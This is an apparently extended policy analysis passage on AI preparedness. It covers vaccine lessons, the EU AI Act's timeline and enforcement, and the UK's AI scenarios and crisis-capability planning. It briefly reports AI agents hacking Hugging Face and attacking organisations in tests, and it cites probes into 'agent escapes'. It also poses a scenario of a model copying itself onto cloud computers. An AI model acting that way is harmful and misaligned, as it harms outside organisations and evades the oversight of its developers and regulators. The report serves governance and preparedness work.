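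Vaccine factories were harder to set up at short notice. A senior official, Alexandra Jones, confirmed to the Inquiry that the UK could not make mRNA vaccines before the pandemic. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) also cites evidence that the government failed to arrange for GSK, the country's second-largest drug company, to make Covid-19 vaccines in the UK.

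Lead times explain much of this. A government can appoint a team or sign a contract in weeks, and companies that already have suitable plants can expand production in months. But the mRNA vaccines depended on 15 years of earlier research, which neither governments nor companies could have fitted into 2020.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The arrival date of transformative AI is also unknown, so some of the same methods should help. Governments can start the slowest work early, pay for several options when they don't know which will succeed, and run steps in parallel. The influenza plan shows the risk of preparing for only one scenario, however likely it seems.

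The vaccine programme is weaker evidence that a century of change could fit into a decade. It shortened the last stage of development by starting from decades of research and removing long waits between steps. It did not show that anyone could have done the earlier research ten times as fast. It also produced just a few closely related products, which much of the world treated as a priority. Society could not give every invention that much attention at once.

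Vaccine developers also had a single, measurable goal, and by counting infections in two groups they could learn within months whether they had met it. A government that changes its schools or liability laws to prepare for AI may need years to learn whether the changes helped, and people may disagree about what counts as success. It also can't pass several liability laws at once and keep the best one, the way it can buy seven vaccines and discard those that fail.

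In 2020 almost every government wanted a vaccine as soon as possible, whereas some people want to accelerate AI and others want to slow it down. A pandemic is also easier to recognise than the arrival of AGI. Few officials doubted that the emergency had begun once hospitals filled, but there may be no equally clear sign for AGI.

Most people wanted the vaccine, but governments still had to persuade others to take it. By July 2021 almost 87 percent of adults in England had received at least one dose, but uptake was lower in poorer areas and in some ethnic minority communities. Hallett blames the lower uptake on false information online and a lack of trust in the authorities, problems that laboratory work could not have fixed.

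### The 100-day target in 2026

CEPI wants the world to be able to develop a safe and effective vaccine against a new pandemic threat in as little as 100 days, less than a third of the time it took in 2020. Modellers estimate that meeting this target for Covid-19 would have saved more than 8 million lives, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*. CEPI plans for most of the work to be done before an outbreak, by developing vaccines for the most dangerous known viruses, studying the virus families likely to produce new ones, and reserving capacity to make one to two billion doses.

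CEPI needs $3.6 billion for 2027 to 2031 and had $1.1 billion in February (Business Standard, *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness*, 2026). In September, Ethiopia, Norway and the UK together pledged $240 million (CEPI, 2026), about a tenth of the shortfall. Political support has also weakened since 2020. In 2025 the United States cancelled more than $700 million for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu, and CEPI replaced only $54 million.

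The response to a later Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo fell far short of the target. Officials declared the outbreak, caused by the Bundibugyo virus, in May 2026. Scientists had known about the virus since 2007, but no vaccine for it had been approved. A hundred days later, in August or early September, no vaccine designed for the virus had begun a trial of whether it prevents the disease. Moderna's vaccine had only started its first safety trial in August, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026).

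In October researchers began testing whether Ervebo, a vaccine against the more common Zaire type of Ebola, also helps against Bundibugyo. Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* quotes a World Health Organization official who expected results to take several months. The first vaccine made specifically for Bundibugyo, from Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, joined the trial on 30 November, six to seven months after the declaration. By then the outbreak had infected over 12,000 people and killed about 6,000, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports that health workers in the region have also faced violence, so a shortage of vaccines is not the only reason the outbreak has been hard to control.

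Uganda began a similar trial much faster in 2025, after a health worker in Kampala died of the Sudan type of Ebola. Researchers prepared the trial in four days, according to RTTNews' *WHO Launches Ebola Vaccine Trial In Uganda* (2025). That virus had no approved vaccine either. But IAVI (2025), the nonprofit that supplied the trial's vaccine, had begun testing it in American volunteers in 2023, and doses were already in Uganda when the outbreak began.

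## The EU AI Act: writing a law while the technology changes

EU policymakers designed the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, for products with one purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. Midway through their work, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which can be used for many purposes. British officials had a similar problem when they prepared for an influenza pandemic and then faced a coronavirus.

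The table sets each legal step beside the AI of its time. The time horizons are METR's.

| Date | Legal step | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, publishes a white paper on regulating AI | OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in full three months earlier |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 is ten months old |
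| December 2022 | National governments agree on their position | ChatGPT is six days old |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament agrees on its position | GPT-4 is three months old, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a deal | Google announces its Gemini models the same week |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI releases its first reasoning model six weeks later |
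| February 2025 | The first bans apply | Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of one hour |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | GPT-5 has a horizon of about 3.5 hours |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | OpenAI's agents hacked another company the month before |

### Sorting AI by its use

The Act places AI systems in four categories, which the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) summarises:

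- **Prohibited practices** include social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition at work or school, with a few exceptions.
- **High-risk systems** are either safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or uses on a list called Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Developers must manage risks, check their data, document the system and allow for human oversight.
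- **Systems with transparency duties** include chatbots, which must disclose that they are AI, and generators of deepfakes.
- **Everything else** has almost no duties under the Act.

This scheme resembles EU safety law for toys or machinery, and it suits products made for a known purpose. But a general-purpose model can write a poem, rank job applicants or look for weaknesses in a computer network. Its developer does not know which firms will use it to rank applicants, and those firms cannot inspect how it works. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for such models.

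The Commission had some warning from GPT-3, which developers could use ten months before the proposal. It could already write essays and simple code without specific training for either. But few people outside the field had tried it, while people were already complaining about hiring software, which the proposal covered.

### Rules for general-purpose models

National governments had started to address general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. Their December 2022 position would have applied some of the high-risk duties to it and left the details to the Commission. Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed separate duties for the developers of large models. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on the models themselves, partly to protect European developers, and suggested codes of conduct instead.

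The deal in December 2023 created two levels of obligations for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data used to train each model. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The negotiators chose the amount of arithmetic used in training as the test for which models belonged in the upper level. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which is about a month's work for 10,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that developers were buying in 2023. The developer must then notify the Commission, but may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the upper level, for example because it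 has very many users.

A common approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces (tokens) in its training data. The table applies this to three models whose developers published both figures.

| Model | Released | N | D | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
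| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | About one-thirtieth |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly four times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | One-third |

### How the threshold has aged

DeepSeek-V3 exposed the main weakness of the Act's training-compute threshold about a year after the deal. Its Chinese developer reported that the model performed about as well as the leading American models of the time, yet the compute used to train it was well below the threshold.

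At the rates MacAskill and Moorhouse use, better algorithms would cut the computation needed for a given performance to a third each year, so a model that needed 10^25 operations in December 2023 would need only about 4 × 10^23 three years later. The largest training runs would grow about 90-fold over the same period. The threshold therefore misses more and more models as capable as those it was meant to cover, and also covers many that are far from the frontier. Perhaps two models exceeded it when negotiators agreed on it, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025.

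No single new number would fix both problems. Raising the threshold would remove older and weaker models from the upper level but miss more efficient ones, while lowering it would do the reverse. Training compute also doesn't measure how long a model reasons before it answers or how many copies work together, both of which matter for agents.

The number still has advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test of dangerousness. It also covers the largest training runs, where new capabilities have usually appeared first. It works reasonably well for deciding which models officials should examine, provided that they also look for dangerous models below it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a lower level of duties starts at around 10^23 operations, so smaller models are not entirely exempt.

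### What arrived late

| Item | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | Late |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2025 | July 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | On time |
| National enforcement authorities | August 2025 | Some countries still choosing them in May 2026 |
| Guidelines on what counts as high-risk | February 2026 | Still in preparation in May 2026 |
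| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | On time |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | August 2027 | Moved to August 2028 |

The standards caused much of the delay. The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system be accurate enough for its purpose, but does not say how accurate that is. European standards bodies were supposed to turn such duties into specifications that engineers could follow. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, explains that a company that meets these standards is presumed to comply with the law.

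The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, seven months before legislators settled the text. Committees of experts from companies, universities and national bodies then had to reach consensus. They had few precedents to copy, because international AI standards mostly covered how an organisation manages its AI, whereas the Act concerns what a particular product might do to people's health, safety and rights. Engineers know how to test a lift's brakes, but there is no comparable agreement on when hiring software is fair enough.

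In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies using AI in the Annex III areas would have had to comply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the national governments dropped the link to that confirmation and kept the 2027 date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates no longer depend on the standards.

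Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, and they avoid arguments about whether the standards are good enough. But the duties cannot start sooner if the standards arrive early. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to either apply the duties without them or postpone them again. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to both missing standards and missing national authorities, so a trigger tied to standards alone would not have been enough.

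Negotiators nearly ran out of time to postpone duties under the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deal expected in late April was delayed because negotiators disagreed over AI in regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties it postponed would have begun. The postponement favoured companies that had waited over those that had already spent money to comply on time.

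### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the office could not fine anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

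The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organisations during tests. In October, the Commission asked both companies about these incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, which include how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. Both companies had replied by 24 November.

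Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relies on unnamed sources, and officially the Commission has only requested information. It has fined neither.

The case will test how far the Act applies to models still being tested inside the companies that develop them. The Act exempts some research before a product goes on sale, but developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that arise during development, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) points out. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Act has a serious gap, because a model's dangerous capabilities exist inside the developer's company before anyone else can use them.

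Investigations may also last longer than the technology they concern. The AI Office directly supervises AI models and some AI products, including products built into the largest online platforms. It normally has five years to fine their operators. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a total of ten years. The Office could then fine a company in 2036 for something its AI did in 2026.

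Officials also depend heavily on what developers tell them. Uuk describes an open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, which asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about training compute and test results. The signatories advocate strict enforcement, but they are right that the EU needs this capacity. The power to inspect a model is of little use without people who can do it, and 36 is a small number for the task.

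### The parts meant to adapt

The Act's authors knew that it would age, and gave the Commission several ways to update it.

| Method | What it can change | Time needed | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, a change the Commission makes itself | Uses within the eight high-risk areas, the compute threshold, documentation rules | Drafting, then three to six months for objections | None to the high-risk list, and apparently none to the threshold |
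| Code of practice | How model developers can show that they comply | About ten months for the first one | In use since August 2025 |
| Yearly review | Nothing directly, but it can recommend changes to the bans and the high-risk list | About a year from the last data to publication | One, in May 2026 |
| Broader reviews | Nothing directly | Due in August 2028, 2029 and 2031 | None yet due |
| New legislation | Anything, including the bans and the eight areas | Eight months for the Omnibus, over three years for the Act | The Omnibus |

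Delegated acts are much faster than passing a law, but Parliament or the governments have three months to block one, and either can extend that period to six. If time horizons double every four months, they would nearly triple in those six months, and drafting the change takes additional time.

The European Commission has so far left the Act's list of high-risk uses unchanged for lack of evidence. For its first yearly review, it examined 3,791 incidents from an international database, consulted national governments and received 547 responses from the public. Most governments saw no need to change the list because its duties did not yet apply and nobody had experience with them, and the Commission agreed to wait. Now that the Omnibus has postponed those duties until December 2027, the Commission may decide to wait again at the next reviews for the same reason. But the Act lets it add a use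 on the basis of potential harm, so it doesn't have to wait until the duties apply.

The review was also out of date when it appeared. It covered incidents only up to May 2025, but the Commission published it in May 2026. Between those dates, the longest time horizon in METR's tables rose from one or two hours to at least 12. One government had suggested banning AI systems intended to create malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other laws probably covered the risk and promised to monitor it. The Hugging Face attack came less than two months later, though such a ban might not have applied to it because OpenAI's models were not built only for hacking.

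Companion chatbots show another limit of the Act, which is that the Commission can add high-risk uses only within the eight existing areas. The Commission found that most self-help chatbots fit none of the listed uses, and adding an area takes new legislation. The Act's review clause, *Article 112*, schedules the first review of the areas for August 2028. By then the high-risk rules will have applied for eight months, rather than the two years originally planned. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before any of the broader reviews is due.

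The code of practice has adapted better because it is not law, so the Commission can update it without a vote in Parliament. The Omnibus made this easier by removing a formal approval step. Independent experts drafted the code with developers, researchers and campaigners, and most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta refused. Its voluntary status also makes it weaker, since a developer may decline to sign and try to show compliance another way.

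New legislation was faster than expected. The yearly review found that the Act did not ban AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. Legislators added a ban to the Omnibus, which was already under negotiation, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. That day the Commission also used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The harm was easy to recognise and almost nobody defended it, so this speed is a poor guide to how quickly the EU could agree on other rules, such as limits for AI that does its own research.

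### Whether the law came too early

Critics have a strong case that the EU regulated too soon. The original proposal barely covered the AI that now worries governments most. The Act's central duties, for high-risk uses, will start more than six and a half years after that proposal, if they start on time. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who advised the Commission on competitiveness, called in September 2025 for a pause in these rules until their drawbacks were clearer. The Omnibus acknowledges that compliance has been more burdensome than expected.

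But the high-risk list addressed real problems. The incidents in the Commission's review included an algorithm that wrongly flagged people on housing benefits for fraud, and more powerful AI does not make such harms disappear. Waiting might not have produced a better design either, because a law drafted in 2023 would probably have focused on chatbots, and by 2026 the urgent problem was agents.

The case for the Act rests on the powers the Commission had in August 2026. If the EU had started work only after the Hugging Face attack and taken as long as it did with the Act, from proposal to enforcement against model developers, it would have gained those powers in late 2031. If it had taken only as long as it did from June 2023, when Parliament proposed separate duties for large models, it would have gained them in autumn 2029. An emergency might have sped up the process, as it did with vaccines,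 but legislators would still have had to create an enforcement office and agree on whom to regulate.

New York's RAISE Act is a better comparison than a hypothetical European law. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after its introduction. It covers only the largest developers, which must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It doesn't cover hiring software or medical devices, so it needs no product standards and no network of authorities in 27 countries.

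New York's legislators could also borrow from the EU's rules, two Californian bills and safety policies that developers had already published. Their law gives the state far less power than the Commission has, with no equivalent right to take a model off the market. Even so, it suggests that a narrow law on large models need not take five years.

The AI Act's model rules, which negotiators added late, have stayed on schedule, while the high-risk rules, which the Commission planned from the start, have not. A single office supervises a small number of model developers, and they could follow a code that took ten months to write. The high-risk rules depend on standards committees, national authorities and thousands of companies all being ready at the same time. The criticism that the law came too early therefore applies much more to the high-risk rules than to the model rules. The EU could have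 passed the powers over large models first and set dates for the rest once the standards existed, but in 2021 almost nobody was asking for those powers.

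## The UK government's AI scenarios and crisis planning

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises UK ministers and departments, wrote five scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030. It produced them quickly for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. The published version, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, came out in April 2025, and a new set replaced it in June 2026.

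A department can test a plan against all five scenarios without first agreeing which is most likely. The scenarios do not specify what to build or when to start, but researchers have since proposed ways to decide both.

### How GO-Science built the first scenarios

GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. It began with 27 questions that mattered greatly for the future of AI but that nobody could answer with confidence, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

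For each uncertainty, officials described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI would only respond to requests under human supervision. At the high end, it would be an early form of AGI that could set its own goals and improve itself. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations

Officials compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made little sense. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and interesting. GO-Science then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty and wrote a narrative for it.

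The experts voted for variety when choosing the final five scenarios, so a scenario's inclusion is not evidence that it is likely. GO-Science left new UK policies out of the scenarios so that a department could add its own proposal and see what would change. It also deliberately left out any largely benign scenario, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action.

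### The 2026 scenarios

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written with the UK's AI Security Institute and its technology department, keeps the method and most of the uncertainties from GO-Science's earlier work. The main change is a sixth uncertainty, labour displacement, which GO-Science had treated as part of how widely people use AI. Separating them makes sense, because a firm can use AI heavily without cutting jobs. GO-Science also rewrote the evidence and all five narratives.

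| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Pace of adoption | Jobs in the UK | Capability score | Adoption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Like electricity in the early 20th century | Losses mostly in junior, routine roles | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | The same, but many companies and countries compete at the frontier | Like the internet in the early 21st century | Large layoffs in the most exposed sectors | 1 | 3 |
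| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Like smartphones in the 2010s | Unemployment stays stable | 3 | 4 |
| Transformation Economy | The same, but two US companies dominate | Unprecedented | Unemployment at recession levels | 3 | 5 |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Unprecedented | Unemployment above recession levels | 5 | 4 |

The scores cover the range that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than today's.

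Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful pair of scenarios for a planner, because equally capable AI leads to very different results in each. A better forecast of AI's abilities would therefore not help a department predict which of the two to expect. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and firms mainly use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole roles, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Lower consumer spending then cancels out almost all the growth from AI, and much of the profit goes abroad.

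The 2026 set also lacks a scenario in which very capable AI spreads slowly. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The 2023 set included such a scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use, but GO-Science merged it into Take-Off. GO-Science acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption if legal, organisational or cultural barriers persist. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this, and radiology has so far followed a similar pattern, so departments should add such a scenario themselves.

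### How well the 2023 assumptions lasted

GO-Science warned in its first report that parts of it might soon become dated, and the low end of its capability range became outdated fastest. In 2023, AI agents could do only "relatively basic tasks" on their own, and GO-Science asked whether truly autonomous agents would be available by 2030. The low end, AI that only responds to requests, was already outdated when the scenarios came out in April 2025, two months after the first model with a time horizon of one hour. By February 2026, the longest time horizon was about 12 hours.

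GO-Science also cited estimates that developers might run out of high-quality language data as early as 2026. AI progress has not stopped, and the 2026 report suggests that public human-written text may run out before 2030 but that developers may be able to continue with synthetic data, images, video and practice environments. Training models to reason also uses less human writing than earlier methods.

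The 2023 report was partly right about who would lead. It predicted that a few companies would stay at the frontier and quickly match any advance by open-source developers. Closed models have kept their lead, but GO-Science now estimates that an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, follows about three months later. Since January 2025, Chinese companies have consistently released open-weight models close behind the best closed ones. A three-month lead may matter to developers competing with each other, but it gives a government very little time to prepare before anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability.

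GO-Science's treatment of self-improving AI changed the most. In 2023 it classed superintelligence, an AI that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks, as a "wildcard" that was possible but unlikely by 2030. In the 2026 scenarios, automated AI research drives the Take-Off scenario from 2029 onwards. Take-Off is slightly less extreme than the wildcard, and GO-Science has not assigned it a probability, but departments are now supposed to test their plans against it routinely.

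GO-Science's five original uncertainties have held up much better than the range of outcomes. When GO-Science reviewed them, it found that they still covered the main questions.

The 2026 report may age in the same way. Its annex states that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. But its introduction gives a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months. That implies a doubling time of

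23 / log₂(180) ≈ 3 months

METR had published almost the same figure five months before the report came out.

In the scenarios where current progress continues, AI can complete tasks by 2030 that take an experienced person a month or longer. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would reach one working month in about May 2028 if it doubled every seven months, and in about May 2027 if it doubled every four. Even in the two scenarios where progress slows, AI can complete software tasks in 2030 that would take a person days. Recent models reportedly reached a time horizon of about a week in November 2026.

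GO-Science says its scenarios do not extrapolate from any single benchmark. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI still struggles with open-ended work in 2030. METR found the same weakness in November, so the scenario remains possible, but its description of software already looks too cautious.

### Whether the scenarios changed any decisions

GO-Science reports that departments have used the scenarios widely to test policies and that they are in regular demand. Its 2026 report names no policy, budget or plan that a department changed as a result. Departments may have changed plans without announcing it, but widespread use alone is weak evidence that the scenarios improved any decision.

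The only case described in detail is from the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. They examined the effects on patients, staff, health services and social care, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about whether the results were credible. They wanted to find where current strategies would fail and which actions would help in several futures.

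The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and argued that the important question was how the health service would use it. This assumption lets officials concentrate on procurement, regulation and staffing. But it also excludes both scenarios in which progress slows, and a health service that plans only for very capable AI might train too few doctors. Following Hinton's advice on radiologists would have led to the same mistake.

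GO-Science could make its scenarios easier to judge by publishing a short record of each test. The record would list the plan, the scenario in which it failed and what officials changed afterwards.

### Robust decision making

Governments usually estimate how likely each crisis is and how much harm it would do, then prepare for those with the greatest expected harm. Mengesha and colleagues call this "predict-then-act" and argue that it works badly for AI because experts disagree so much about the probabilities. Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND helped develop, starts from the available plans instead. Planners test each plan against many futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and change it until it does acceptably well in most of those futures. They also agree on signs that would make them reconsider the plan. Dutch flood planners and the US military use related methods.

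One way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future:

regret = loss under this plan − smallest loss under any plan

A government deciding how to prepare for emergencies caused by AI could wait, set up a small standby team with legal powers ready to use, or create a full agency. The table gives invented losses in millions of pounds, including the cost of the plan and the harm from any emergency.

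| Plan | Slow Burn | Augmented Growth | Take-Off | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 300 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Standby team | 50 | 100 | 700 | 200 |
| Full agency | 400 | 400 | 500 | 400 |

Waiting is best in Slow Burn and the full agency is best in Take-Off, but the standby team has the smallest maximum regret. If the government considers only these two scenarios, the standby team also has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of Take-Off is between about 4 and 64 percent. A minister who puts that chance at 10 percent and another who puts it at 60 percent could therefore agree on the standby team.

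The result still depends on estimates of harm, which may be as uncertain as the probabilities. If the standby team's loss in Take-Off were more than £900 million, the full agency would have the lowest maximum regret instead. The choice of scenarios matters too, since planners who left out Take-Off would find little reason to build the agency. Robust decision making lets people act with less agreement, but they still have to agree on which futures to test and roughly how bad each would be.

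### The short horizon of the national risk assessment

The National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the UK's public risk register, is a clear example of predict-then-act. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Their sources are a 2018 article and a 2021 House of Lords report, so the government may have changed these rules since.

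A two-year horizon is reasonable for deciding which risks emergency services should be ready for next winter, because officials can estimate them with some confidence. It is poorly suited to deciding which long preparations to begin, because most will finish too late if officials add a threat to the assessment only two years before it arrives.

Mengesha and colleagues also object that the government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency. They consider the National Capabilities Assessment the only current way for the government to prepare for sudden AI emergencies, but say it lacks a suitable set of AI scenarios. In 2026 the assessment examined all 23 of the government's capabilities for responding to emergencies, whatever the cause, and for the first time a separate team tried to find flaws in the results.

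### Matching government capabilities to AI crises

Capability-based planning uses scenarios to work out what a government must be able to do. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and could anyone legally order the cloud company to shut the model down? Officials can ask these questions without knowing how likely the scenario is.

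In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot of this approach for AI. They covered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each, they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario for every combination. For cyber threats, the features were whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether a person approved the AI's actions. They aimed to cover very different crises instead of the most likely ones.

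This method addresses a weakness in earlier planning. When the US government drew up a list of capabilities for national emergencies in the 2000s, 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism, so the list favoured counterterrorism. Choosing the features in advance lets other people see and challenge such bias, though it does not remove it.

The researchers defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing the deployment of an AI system. They listed 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, which give 1,820 pairs. For each pair, a rater first asks whether the capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores from 1 to 3 both the capability's effectiveness (E) and the harm its use would cause to others (X).

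A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. Two of the rules in the pilot are

no-regret: the capability meets a need, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

decisive: E = 3 and X ≤ 2

The no-regret rule selects capabilities that help without doing serious harm, while the decisive rule selects only those that could change the course of the crisis. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The decisive rule was an exception, with mobilising institutions meeting it in only 4 percent of scenarios and containing deployment in 32 percent.

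Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this stability holds up, a government could act before deciding how much risk it will accept. But the stability may come partly from the rules themselves. All except the decisive rule require the same minimum effectiveness, so they should produce similar rankings. The decisive rule requires more, and only it changes the order. Coordination may be useful in most crises, but a government that prepared only to coordinate could still lack the power to stop an AI system.

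Raters in the pilot also judged that governments would usually need to prepare in advance all but one of the 13 capabilities they assessed. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. Biological and cyber crises were less demanding, because existing institutions could handle part of the response.

These results are very preliminary. The team assessed only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each. The raters were the researchers, not a panel of experts in emergency response. They imagined a generally competent government instead of checking what the UK or any other country can do. Every scenario fits at least two of GO-Science's five futures, but most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. The rankings should not guide spending yet, though the method is worth repeating with more raters.

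Two of the recommendations cost little and do not depend on the exact ratings. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, and to check whether officials have working relationships with the companies and foreign regulators they would need. They cite Chatham House research that found governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, not beforehand.

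The method does not specify when a government should start building the more expensive capabilities. The researchers left that question out deliberately.

### When to act

In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are useful whenever transformative AI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timeline. Expert staff, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are useful on any timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if powerful AI will come soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it will not. The researchers then match different policies to different kinds of evidence.

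| Policy | When to act | What the government needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | When a developer or tester demonstrates a dangerous capability, even in an unreleased model | Access to unreleased models and staff who can test them |
| Research, computing infrastructure and training experts | Continuously, whatever the latest forecast | Steady funding, because stopping and restarting is costly |
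| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity visibly change | Money, retraining places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs |

The last column is the most important for deciding how early to start preparing. A government can wait for evidence before paying workers more support, but setting up the system to deliver it may take years of legislation and administration. Officials also cannot respond to a dangerous capability if nobody can test for it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that security planners assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would be much worse than building testing facilities too soon.

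Their approach to economic policy is riskier, because it assumes disruption will unfold over several years. They acknowledge that if AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, retraining might not help, since comparable new jobs might not appear in time. In Transformation Economy, large job losses begin in 2029 and reach recession levels by 2030, which would leave a government very little time to observe the effects before responding.

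Sarma and colleagues also doubt that governments should set "trip wires" that automatically start a policy. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay hard for years, yet no single result changed policy dramatically. Officials struggle to choose the right threshold in advance, experts dispute its importance when AI crosses it, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. But their summary recommends clear triggers for reassessment, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. These positions are compatible if reaching a threshold starts a review and leaves officials free to choose the response.

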